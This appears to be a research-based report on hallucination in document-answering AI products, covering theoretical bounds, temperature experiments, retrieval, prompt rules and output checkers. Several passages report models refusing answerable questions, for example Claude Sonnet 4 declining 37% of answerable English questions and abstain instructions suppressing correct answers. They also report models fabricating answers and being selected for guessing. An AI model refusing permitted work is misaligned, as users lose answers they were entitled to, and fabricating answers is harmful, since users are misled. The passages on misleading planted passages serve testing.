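A program outside the model can enforce a rule exactly if it can test whether the output meets the rule. It can reject finished drafts that break the rule, or set the probability of every forbidden word-piece to zero during generation. Either method can support an absolute claim about the property tested, as long as the software works and nothing bypasses it.

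Format is the simplest property to enforce. The vendor can force the assistant to answer every fee question with an amount in pounds, but "£15" and "£60" both satisfy this rule. A strict format can also increase errors. If it rules out "I don't know", the remaining weights on the cancellation question are 6 and 3, and the chance of the wrong answer rises from 60% to 67%.

Software can also guarantee that every linked citation leads to a real document by looking each one up in a database. Kalai and colleagues observe that a database of publication titles is more reliable for this than a neural network. The same kind of lookup could support LexisNexis's narrow promise, but in both cases the answer may still misstate the document or contain errors in sentences without a citation.

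Verbatim quotation can guarantee more, since the software can search the source for the exact words and reject a quotation that doesn't match. This check would stop the assistant from misquoting the terms, but it would not help the subscriber who is moving to a village outside the network. The assistant could correctly quote "£15 for each remaining month" to her and leave out the exception under which she owes nothing. Exact quotations from last year's price list or the planted forum post would also pass. The software still wouldn't check the assistant's own sentences around the quotation.

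To enforce refusal when the search finds nothing, the software can send a fixed message without calling the model, so the model cannot invent an answer. But it is hard to tell when the search has found nothing, because a search that ranks passages by closeness to the question always has a closest passage. A question about student discounts might bring up the price list, and the model would run with no relevant information. The vendor can require a minimum closeness, but a low minimum lets such passages through, and a high one makes the assistant refuse questions that the documents do answer.

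Buyers usually care whether the source supports the answer, and no simple comparison of text can settle that. AWS's check, for example, estimates support with a score, which can be wrong. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors relative to a supplied document, because anyone who can detect such errors by comparing the answer with the source can filter them out. This is encouraging for products that answer from documents, though the filter can only be as good as the detection.

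A vendor could build a product that cannot invent anything. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The broadband company could have its staff write and check 200 answers, and have the software return one only when a subscriber's question exactly matches a stored question. The product would make no errors as long as the stored answers were right and current, but it would leave most subscribers without an answer, because they rarely phrase a question exactly as the staff did. If the company used a language model to match questions to answers, the product would help more people but could sometimes pick the wrong answer.

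### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The database product is relevant to the popular claim that theorists have proved hallucination inevitable in language models. The proofs are sound, but they apply only to particular models under certain assumptions.

Kalai and Vempala studied models at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They assumed conditions more favourable than real ones. Every training document is true, contains at most one fact and is drawn independently from an unchanging source, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, so no rule can be used to infer those missing from the training data. No unseen claim is much more likely to be true than the rest.

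The last assumption is calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Similarly, if a calibrated model produces certain pieces of information 1% of the time, they make up about 1% of real text.

Under these assumptions, the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus any miscalibration and some small corrections. That share is a standard estimate of how often the next fact will be new. A calibrated model must therefore assign about that much probability to claims that are not in its training data. The training data doesn't show which of these claims are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. If half of all posts about lunch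 appear only once in the training data, about half of the model's statements about lunch will be false.

References to published articles usually appear many times, for instance in CVs and indexes, so the theorem does not imply that a model must invent them. The same is probably true of frequently cited court cases.

*Innovation* (2026) defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents, so "false" here means "unsupported" by that source. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true. A buyer who cares about truth would count hallucinations differently.

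In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and to training data that includes "I don't know". Their proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Take a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and use the model to sort them by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then:

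error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the model sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training data provide no way to tell right birthdays from wrong ones, the misclassification rate is high, and so is the error rate.

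"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Correction terms lower this minimum, and they matter when the training set is small. They total about one percentage point with a billion training examples and about twelve with a million.

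Both bounds subtract δ, so they are weak for a badly calibrated model. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it rewards accurate probabilities. Later training need not do so, and a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is badly calibrated but never wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. A customer-service product would normally use a model with further training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain. OpenAI, which employed three of the paper's four authors, sells language models and has an interest in this conclusion. But readers don't have to trust the company, because anyone can check the counterexample of the database with a calculator.

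A model that can abstain may still guess. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring a guess can raise the score but never lower it, so developers who select models by accuracy tend to select models that guess. OpenAI compares two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy despite making almost three times as many errors, although the newer one was also wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still raise the score when the search finds no clear answer.

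To abstain usefully, an assistant also needs some sign of which answers are doubtful. In the hundred-question example, the top candidate has a 60% chance on every question, whether it is right or wrong. If the assistant answers only when that chance exceeds 50%, it answers everything and makes 30 errors. If the threshold is 70%, it answers nothing. To do better, it would need other evidence, such as a comparison with the source.

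Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a more sweeping argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a computable function, one that a program can carry out, and count it as hallucinating if its output ever differs from the correct one. To prove that every model hallucinates, they list all the models and all possible questions, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one question, and a variant of the construction makes each one wrong on infinitely many.

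This proof constructs a ground truth specifically so that the models' answers will contradict it. It gives no estimate of how often a model errs on questions that people ask, and infinitely many errors can still be a negligible share of an infinite set. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar argument in reply. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as a mismatch. They also state that the theorem does not apply once a model can draw on outside knowledge such as a database. It therefore doesn't cover products with retrieval, including the broadband assistant, but this doesn't show that such products are accurate.

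In some areas of mathematics, a system can avoid ever being wrong only by abstaining on some questions that have answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows this for formal theories that include ordinary arithmetic. No program that always finishes with a response can say "yes" to every statement such a theory proves and "no" to every statement it disproves, so one that is never wrong must abstain on some of those statements. This is a worst-case limit, and Imamura notes that it gives no estimate of error rates in real products.

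The limit also doesn't affect a fixed list of questions about broadband contracts, since a stored table of answers could cover them all. The theorems here don't rule out a "hallucination-free" product, and a vendor can't cite them to claim that errors on such questions are unavoidable. But a vendor can make the "hallucination-free" claim true by having the product decline almost every question, so a buyer who is promised zero errors also needs to know what share of questions the product answers.

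## Experiments that vary the temperature

Researchers can measure how much temperature matters in practice by asking a real model the same questions at several temperatures and keeping everything else the same. The formula does not give the size of the effect. In the hundred-question example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 either added 19 right answers or removed nine, depending on how often the model's top candidate was right.

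### A test with invented documents

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) varied the temperature of 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Roig works for a vendor, Kamiwaza AI.

Roig filled a database with invented entities and facts, then used templates rather than a language model to turn it into documents. Since the facts were invented, the models being tested could not have learned them in training. Roig also knew the right answer to every question, so a program could mark the answers. Some questions asked for a fact in a single document, and others required the model to combine several documents. A third group of questions had no answer, because they asked about an entity that appeared in no document or a detail that a particular document left out. Roig calculated each model's fabrication rate from this third group.

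Roig tested all 35 models with 32,000 tokens (word-pieces) of input, very roughly 24,000 words. Of these, 26 were also tested with 128,000 tokens and 11 with 200,000. Roig ran each configuration eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1). The experiment used 172 billion tokens, about 99% of them input, so the total mostly reflects how much text the models read rather than how many different questions they answered.

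At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5, a model by the Chinese developer Z.ai, had the lowest fabrication rate, inventing answers to 1.19% of the unanswerable questions. The median rate was about 25%, and the highest was 78%. Rates usually rose with longer input. The lowest was 3.19% at 128,000 tokens, and no model got below 10% at 200,000. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000.

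These are best-case figures, because Roig took each model's lowest rate across all temperatures and types of hardware. Picking the lowest of several noisy results makes a model look slightly better than a buyer should expect. At temperature 0, for instance, GLM 4.5's rate was 1.59% on one type of hardware and 1.88% on another.

The broadband assistant receives only a few passages with each question, so the results for the shortest input match its situation most closely. Even those don't apply directly to it, because Roig tested models on their own, without a vendor's search or output check.

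### Finding facts and inventing them

Roig found that a model can be good at finding facts in documents but bad at noticing when a fact is missing. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, were almost equally good at answering questions from a single document, with best scores of 91% and 90%. But GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3% of the unanswerable questions, while Llama 3.1 70B invented answers to 50%. Llama 4 Maverick found 97% of the facts and still had a fabrication rate of 28%.

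Roig calls finding facts and avoiding fabrication weakly correlated abilities, but in this sample the models that rarely fabricated were all good at finding facts. All seven models with fabrication rates under 10% found at least 91% of the facts, and the models that found fewer than 70% all had fabrication rates of about 40% or more. However, models that were good at finding facts were often poor at avoiding fabrication.

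Suppose the broadband vendor tests its assistant on 500 questions taken from the help articles and reports 97% accuracy. All of the questions have answers in those articles, so a buyer can't learn from the figure what the assistant would tell the subscriber who asks about a student discount. Roig suspects that developers have to train resistance to fabrication separately, because it varied more between model families than with size. The Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had a fabrication rate of 27%, worse than much smaller models from other families.

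### Whether zero temperature increases fabrication

Roig states in the abstract that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for the majority of models. If that were right, a vendor that set its product's temperature to 0 to keep it factual would usually make it fabricate more. The evidence is a count of how many of 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware had their best result at temperature 0 and how many had it at one of the three higher settings.

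| Measure | Best at 0 | Best at 0.4, 0.7 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Finding facts in one document | 42 | 48 |
| Combining several documents | 51 | 39 |
| Avoiding fabrication | 42 | 48 |

The count compares temperature zero with three higher settings combined. If temperature had no effect, each of the four settings would have the lowest fabrication in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, which is 22 or 23. Temperature zero had the lowest in 42, nearly twice as many. The three higher settings accounted for the other 48, an average of 16 each. The table therefore does not support the statement that temperature zero raises fabrication for most models.

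Roig's result also doesn't establish that a temperature of zero is better on average. Zero is at one end of the range, so it can often come out best without being better on average. If fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half of the 90 combinations and fell steadily in the other half, zero would be best in 45 and worst in 45. The combinations also overlap, because Roig ran some models on several types of hardware and at several lengths, so they are much less evidence than 90 separate models would be.

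A fairer test would compare each model's fabrication rate at temperature 0 with its rate at one other setting, such as 0.7. Roig is releasing the raw outputs, so others could make that comparison. The paper describes the full trend for very few models. One is DeepSeek V3.1, whose fabrication rate with 128,000 tokens of input rose from 7.7% at 0 to 9.8% at 1. That result conflicts with the abstract's statement, though it comes from only one model.

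The evidence on the size of the effect is better. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about two percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst models was more than 70 points. Roig later describes the two points as an accuracy advantage for a temperature of zero, but they are the gap between the best and worst temperatures, whichever those were.

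Even that small gap is probably partly noise, since the best of four results will beat the worst by some margin even when the setting makes no difference. One large Qwen model, run at temperature 0 on two servers with the same type of Nvidia hardware, had fabrication rates of 24.0% on one and 21.6% on the other.

Some models were more sensitive to temperature. Overall accuracy varied by almost eight points for the largest Llama 3.1 model and by nearly nine for a very small one. On questions that required combining documents, the gap reached 12 points for GLM 4.6. A vendor could therefore benefit from testing several temperatures on its own model and task, but would have no general reason to expect a temperature of 0 to give the best accuracy.

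### Answers that never end

Temperature had a clearer effect on another failure, in which models sometimes repeat the same text until they reach the maximum length and the user gets no usable answer. Roig counted every answer that reached the maximum length as this kind of failure. Such failures were rare with 32,000 tokens of input but became more common with longer input, especially at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens, the rate was 14% at temperature 0, 11% at 0.4, 6% at 0.7 and 2% at 1. In all ten cases that Roig lists, the rate was lower at temperature 1 than at 0, and in eight of them it fell with each increase in temperature.

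Roig found that these failures were up to 48 times as common at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, which is likely to be the paper's most quoted comparison. That ratio comes from GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, where the rate fell from 2.59% to 0.05%, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. Small rates can still matter to a busy service. Roig estimates that a rate of 0.29% would mean about 640 failed questions a month for a company whose 1,000 users each ask ten questions a day.

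Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found the same pattern in a different setting. They gave competition mathematics problems to open-weight reasoning models and counted a response as looping if it contained the same long phrase at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. In one family, the smallest model looped in 76% of its responses at low temperature and the largest in 37%. Harder problems usually caused more looping. Several models that were trained to follow instructions and don't produce long intermediate working looped very little.

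Pipis and colleagues trace the loops to what a model fails to learn. Suppose the training examples move on to a new step of the argument 70% of the time and repeat an earlier point 30% of the time. If the model has not learned which of five possible new steps is right, it spreads the 70% over all five and gives each 14%. Repeating is then the most probable single option, and at temperature 0 the software picks it every time. At temperature 1 the model moves on 70% of the time, though usually to a wrong step. They call a higher temperature a stopgap because it gets the model out of the loop without supplying the missing knowledge, and responses remain longer than necessary.

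A vendor that sets its product's temperature to 0 for reliability may therefore be increasing one type of failure. The risk is probably small for the broadband assistant, because its input and answers are short. It would be larger for a product that reads whole contracts or case files, and NetDocuments recommends the lowest setting for most legal work. Users can notice a looping answer more easily than an invented fee.

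### Other tasks and models

Roig's results come from a single test method, and Roig notes that nobody has replicated them with another. Several smaller experiments on different tasks also found that temperature had little effect on accuracy.

The cleanest of these experiments is in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026). They wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The models had to answer from what they had learned in training, without any documents. A response counted as complete recall if it gave every documented answer and nothing wrong, and as failed recall if it gave no documented answer or included a wrong one.

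Pan and colleagues used different temperatures for different models in their main comparison, so they checked whether this had affected the results. They ran four open-weight models at temperatures 0 and 1, with all other settings fixed. Complete recall differed by at most 0.46 percentage points, or about five questions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. It was slightly higher at temperature 0 for one model and slightly lower for the other three. Failed recall differed more, by up to 1.37 points, and was lower at temperature 0 for three of the four models. That might be a small benefit of low temperature, but the paper reports significance tests only for complete recall.

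Individual answers can differ even when the total score barely changes. If 30 wrong answers become right and 35 right answers become wrong, the score falls by only five, though 65 answers have changed. A vendor that changes the temperature cannot assume that the answers a customer has already checked will stay the same, even if the overall score does.

In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues tested four older models of about seven billion parameters on health questions that came with supporting text, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. They extracted the facts stated in each answer and scored, from 0 to 1, how similar these were to the facts in a reference answer and in the supporting text. For three of the models, no average score varied by more than about 0.04 across the four temperatures. Some of the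 highest scores came at a temperature of 0.3.

The exception was Falcon-7B, whose similarity to the reference answers on one of the two sets of questions fell from 0.60 at temperature 0 to 0.47 at temperature 1. Its similarity to the supporting text fell by about as much, and it also did worse on the other set. Falcon-7B was the weakest of the four models and served as a baseline for the other three, which developers had tuned to follow instructions. A low temperature helps a model like this, perhaps because a model without such tuning leaves more probability on poor continuations, which a higher temperature makes more likely.

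These scores are not error rates, because an answer that gives the cancellation fee as £15 instead of £60 could still share most of its content with the right answer and score well. The study is therefore better evidence that the general content of answers stays stable than that the number of wrong answers stays stable.

Experiments with proprietary models are mostly older or smaller. *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications* (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at nine temperatures. The accuracy of both models stayed between 98.0% and 98.4% at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Above 1.5, the models increasingly failed to produce output in the required format, and about 7% of the trials had no usable result at a temperature of 2. Accuracy on the remaining trials did not fall, possibly because the harder ones had dropped out.

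*Benchmarking large language models for identifying transcription factor regulatory interactions* (2025) asked models whether particular proteins switch genes on or off. On one type of question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47.2% at its default temperature and 46.6% at 0, while the variation between runs shrank from 1.0 to 0.2 points. On another type, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 32.3% at the default, with a variation of 7 points, and 26.7% at 0, with no variation. That drop was within the range of the default runs, so it may be chance, but the lower temperature made the model more consistent without making it more accurate.

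One small experiment found opposite trends for the same model. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite personal documents at four temperatures and counted problems such as invented content. Without safeguards, the average fell from 2.48 problems per document at temperature 0 to 1.80 at temperature 1. With safeguards, it rose from 0.12 to 0.24, an increase from three problems in total to six. The fall without safeguards could easily be chance because the documents differed so much from one another. A vendor could cite either result to support its preferred temperature.

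### Results that favour a low temperature

In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict most of this evidence. They tested five models on three sets of general-knowledge questions and raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2 in steps of 0.2, asking each question ten times at every step. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model on every set of questions. The smaller models sometimes lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

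The result depends on how the researchers chose the questions. For each model and question set, they kept 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0 and discarded the rest. Accuracy at temperature 0 was therefore 100% by design, and a higher temperature could lower it but not raise it. The experiment could not detect any gains that a higher temperature might have produced on the discarded questions.

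A researcher who keeps only the questions a product answers correctly at temperature 0 can find the same drop in accuracy whether a higher temperature harms the product or helps it. In the hundred-question example, the broadband assistant answers 70 questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, accuracy on those 70 falls from 100% to 60%, and accuracy on all 100 falls from 70% to 51%. In the reversed version, the assistant answers only 30 correctly at temperature 0. Accuracy on those 30 also falls from 100% to 60% at temperature 1, but accuracy on all 100 rises from 30% to 39%.

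Fastowski and colleagues selected the questions this way to measure how robust a model's factual knowledge is, and the design suits that purpose. It shows that a higher temperature can make a model lose right answers. People's names were lost first, while numbers and places tended to survive. The researchers also tested temperatures up to 2, twice the maximum on Chatbase's slider, so the steepest losses may occur at settings a customer couldn't choose.

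Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, provide better evidence for a low temperature, but only for one kind of error. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the original, such as a finding about aspirin in a particular group of patients restated as a general claim about aspirin. At temperature 0, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

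A 76% fall in the odds of a broad conclusion means a smaller percentage fall in its frequency. If 60% of summaries contained one at temperature 0.7, about 26% would at 0, which is still a large difference. The objection to the previous study does not apply here, because the texts were not selected from those the models had already handled well. However, only 400 of the summaries came from temperature 0. The definition of a broad conclusion also includes a change from the past tense to the present, which matters less in a broadband company's help articles than in medicine. The closest equivalent for the assistant would be omitting the exception for customers who move outside the network, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not test anything like that.

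### What the experiments mean for a product

The small and large effects are compatible because the experiments had different designs. When researchers scored all the questions at temperatures between 0 and 1, most models' scores rose or fell by no more than a few points. The large drops came from a weak model, from questions the model had already answered correctly, or from one type of error. The formula predicts this pattern if a low temperature preserves some right answers and also makes models repeat some wrong ones.

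A buyer who learns that a product runs at a low temperature therefore has little reason to expect fewer factual errors than at a moderate setting, but better reason to expect consistent answers. The buyer would learn far more by asking which model the product uses, since in Roig's test the effect of model choice was over thirty times the typical effect of temperature. No one in these experiments tried to make a model fail, so the results are not evidence about adversarial errors.

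The experiments also leave out today's strongest models. Most of the models tested are open-weight ones well behind the best, and the proprietary ones are old or small. Roig ran the tests around Christmas 2025. The four models in Pan and colleagues' temperature check had complete recall on 11% to 23% of the questions, compared with 52% for Kimi K3, the strongest model in their main comparison. Temperature might matter even less for a stronger model if it gives almost all the probability to one answer, but these experiments did not test that. Customers cannot run the experiment on models such as Claude Fable 5, whose supplier has fixed the temperature.

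## Experiments with instructions, retrieval and output checks

In most experiments, changing the temperature moved error rates by only a few points. Other parts of a configured product can matter much more. Researchers test each part by running the same questions with and without it. The results should include both the errors that remain and the good answers lost.

### An instruction to use only the documents

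In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested an instruction much like the one in the broadband assistant's system prompt. Mohammadi wrote 30 cases about UK immigration, university admissions and software. Each had a three-part question and reference material that usually covered only one or two of the parts. For example, a student might ask about tuition, living costs and part-time work when the material covers only tuition. Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question five times.

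When the models received the material without being told how to use it, Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama on 90%. Mohammadi then added "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the models to say when something was not covered. The rates fell to zero for Haiku and 6% for Llama. Haiku still answered all the parts the material covered, while Llama declined 7% of them.

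That is a large effect for one added instruction, although the test was small and one person wrote all of it. Most of the remaining errors made the material sound more definite than it was. For example, a model gave 6.5 as the required English score when the material gave it as the requirement for most programmes. The broadband assistant makes a similar mistake when it gives the cancellation fee without the exception for customers who move outside the network. The measured rate of such errors depended on which model judged the answers. Haiku flagged an unsupported addition in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 17% and 19% of the same answers.

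Some models decline many more answerable questions. In the main part of *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 37% of the English questions and 15% of the Japanese ones, even though the supplied text was sufficient to answer them.

### Missing documents and wrong documents

Mohammadi instructed the models both to use only the material and to admit gaps. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, separated the two instructions. Every prompt instructed the model to answer only from five supplied passages, and some also instructed it to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information.

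Setiawan gave three small open-weight models 1,000 general-knowledge questions with five passages each, and varied the passages. In one version all five came from the right sources, and in another none contained the answer. For 532 of the questions, Setiawan also edited a passage to support a wrong answer and put it among four that did not contain any answer. When the question was who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", for example, the edited passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

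The table shows the share of questions the models answered, averaged over the three models and two question sets. The last two rows show results for setups that add a second step to the instruction to abstain.

| Measure | No answer in passages | Wrong answer in passages | Right passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | about 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Also abstain if information is insufficient | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
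| Also reason about sufficiency first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare with the model's memory | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check passages against the model's memory | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

When the passages contained no answer, the models usually abstained even without being told to, perhaps because the required response format offered "abstain" as a choice and the passages were short. In Roig's tests, where the models had far more text to read, the median model invented answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

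The instruction to abstain helped much less when a passage supported a wrong answer. The models still answered 41.6% of those questions, and 63% of the answers repeated the planted error. To follow the instruction, a model has to judge whether the passages contain enough information, and the edited passage seemed to contain enough. A broadband assistant that reads last year's price list has the same problem, because the list seems to answer a question about current prices.

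The instruction also suppressed correct answers. When the models had the right passages, it turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 46% of those answers had been correct. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient made little further difference. The three prompts ask for different things, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when a vendor rewords the same rule.

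The last two measures had the model answer the question again, this time without any passages. In the simpler version, the software withheld the original answer if it disagreed with a confident answer from memory. This caught most of the planted errors, but it also withheld about half of the answers that the model got right with the instruction alone. This check would suit the broadband company badly, because the company supplies documents so that the assistant doesn't have to rely on memory. In the other version, which withheld 31% of the right answers, a separate small model checked whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. Setiawan offers both checks as diagnostic tools rather than measures to build into a product.

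### What retrieval adds

Setiawan's experiment also roughly measures how much documents help. The models answered 12% of the 532 questions correctly from memory, and between 53% and 73%, depending on the model, when given the right passages. The comparison is not exact, because the models could abstain when they had no passages, and one abstained on 95% of the questions in one set. It also leaves out search failures, since Setiawan chose passages from the right sources. Still, a gain of at least 40 points is far larger than the typical effect of temperature.

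When Setiawan replaced two of the five good search results with irrelevant passages, the share of the models' answers that exactly matched the reference answer fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%.

Larger models with access to sources still produce unsupported statements. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) checked whether models' answers to shopping and gaming requests were grounded in sources. GPT-5.1 passed 70.8% of these checks and Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.0%. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* reports a test in which seven leading models used official documents to answer health professionals' questions about medicines. Depending on the model, 24% to 65% of responses contained something the documents did not support. Blue Guardrails sells a tool for finding such errors, so it benefits from high figures. The test also counts a long response as a failure if a single statement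 in it is unsupported.

### Layered safeguards for rewriting CVs

*Grounded Optimization*, the July 2026 study of automated document rewriting, tested several safeguards together. The task was to rewrite 25 invented CVs to suit job advertisements that the researchers had designed to lead a model to make things up. For example, if a CV mentioned only Amazon's cloud services and the advertisement required Microsoft's, the model might add Microsoft's to the CV.

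The system had five safeguards. The prompt listed facts that the model must not change and gave the release dates of technologies so that the model would not add them to jobs that ended before those dates. One program looked for newly added cloud services and restored the original text if it found any. Another checked that no job, or large part of a job description, was missing. Finally, a second language model reviewed the result. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-nano made 2.48 detected errors per CV without the safeguards and 0.12 with all five, a fall of 95%.

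The method guaranteed part of that fall. The program that removed added cloud services used the same function as the detector that later counted them, so it removed every addition the detector could recognise. The count was therefore bound to be zero, even if some additions remained. Added cloud services made up 55 of the 62 errors without safeguards. The other errors fell from seven to three, or by 57%.

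The study acknowledges the overlap, but its other results suggest that the safeguards helped. Across all three models tested, errors outside the cloud category fell from 58 to seven.

The prompt rules alone reduced the detected errors from 62 to zero. This is better evidence than the headline figure because the program that removed cloud services was off in that run, so the detector was counting what the model had actually written. The paper argues that weaker models and higher temperatures also call for the other safeguards, but it tests the prompt rules alone only with GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0.

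The model may also have made errors despite the detected count of zero, because the detector for invented content checked only company names and job titles. It would have missed a claim that an applicant "reduced latency by 90%" that had no basis in the original CV.

### Five procedures for industrial use

Freeman and colleagues tested five ways of getting more consistent answers about heating equipment and business software. They compared each with a plain request to the same model, GPT-5, and repeated each comparison 100 times with the same question.

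GPT-5 also judged the results. It received the two answers in random order, rated their accuracy, clarity and directness, and gave an overall verdict of "Better", "Same" or "Worse" for the answer that used the procedure.

| Procedure | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add descriptions to the equipment data | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide the work among four specialised agents | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Add a glossary of technical abbreviations | 77 | 22 | 1 |
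| Repeat the request until two answers are similar | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Extract the facts first, then write the answer | 34 | 25 | 41 |

The top result resembles retrieval, because the researchers supplied information that the model would otherwise have lacked. Besides a valve's name and reading, they included what the component did, its normal range and what a fault would cause. A vendor could describe the result as "better in 100% of tests", which a buyer might mistake for 100% accuracy, but the answer could be better than the plain one every time and still be wrong. All 100 trials used the same question, so they don't show how well the procedure would work on a different fault.

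Freeman and colleagues warn that a model acting as judge may favor answers that are longer or written in its own style. One person reviewed 20 of the trials with added descriptions and agreed with the verdicts, but found that the judge penalized wordiness less than an engineer might. The study didn't measure an error rate, so it can't show how much any of the procedures reduced errors.

A sensible-looking change to the instructions can make the output worse. In the worst result, the model extracted the facts and then wrote from them alone, losing requirements from the original request such as monitoring and security. After the researchers included the original request in the second step, the judge preferred the procedure in eight of ten trials.

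### Checkers that block unsupported answers

A vendor can also let the model write freely and withhold the answers that a checker finds unsupported. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe such a system from their company, FlowX.AI. They use "zero hallucination" for a system that catches errors before they reach the user, but they accept that some will still get through.

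Their experiment tested a simplified version of one part of the system, a program that compares names, figures and phrases in an answer with the source. They ran it on 2,700 responses by older models, in which human readers had marked unsupported or contradictory passages. Of all the responses, 65.1% had no marked errors. After the researchers withheld the half that the program scored as least supported, 76.0% of the remaining responses had none.

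Of every 100 responses, 35 contained a hallucination. The program withheld 23 of these and let 12 through. It also withheld 27 good responses, so it blocked more good responses than bad ones.

A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did better as a checker. Given a bad response and a good one, it would score the bad one as riskier about 85% of the time, compared with 64% for the program. Averaging the two scores did not improve on Haiku alone. Răduță and colleagues published these results even though they do little to promote the claim of "zero hallucination".

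Dedicated checkers are not clearly better than general models. *HalluGuard* (2025) compared several models on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Reported scores ranged from about 74% to 77%. GPT-4o scored 75.9%, and MiniCheck, a specialised checker, scored 77.4%.

Suppose the broadband assistant writes 1,000 answers, 50 of them unsupported, and the vendor adds a checker that is right 76% of the time on both good and bad answers. The checker blocks 38 of the 50 unsupported answers and lets 12 through, but it also blocks 228 of the 950 good answers, almost a quarter. Among the 734 answers that subscribers receive, the error rate is 1.6%, substantially lower than the original 5%.

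### Outside tests of vendors' filters

Outsiders have tested several commercial filters, but many of the testers sell competing products. Blue Guardrails compared its own tool with six others, including filters from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Vectara, on 483 responses to the questions about medicines. Its tool classified 94.4% of the responses correctly. The other six scored between 53.6% and 62.3%, and Amazon's did best among them. About 45% of the responses contained a hallucination, so a filter that let everything through would have scored about 55%.

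Shelf, which sells knowledge-management software, tested Microsoft's filter separately. The filter missed almost two-thirds of the hallucinated answers, and more than a quarter of the answers it flagged were fine. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* also ranked Microsoft and Google below the company's own tools. Both tests found that some large suppliers' filters miss a lot, but buyers should give little weight to a vendor's ranking of its own product as the best.

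The rankings also depend on the test. One of Guardrails AI's two top performers is a version of MiniCheck, which was among the six tools that Blue Guardrails found barely better than guessing. *AI Hallucination Detection Tools* (Ermut, June 2026) reports much better results for two other checkers, which were 90% and 91% accurate on 100 answers to factual questions.

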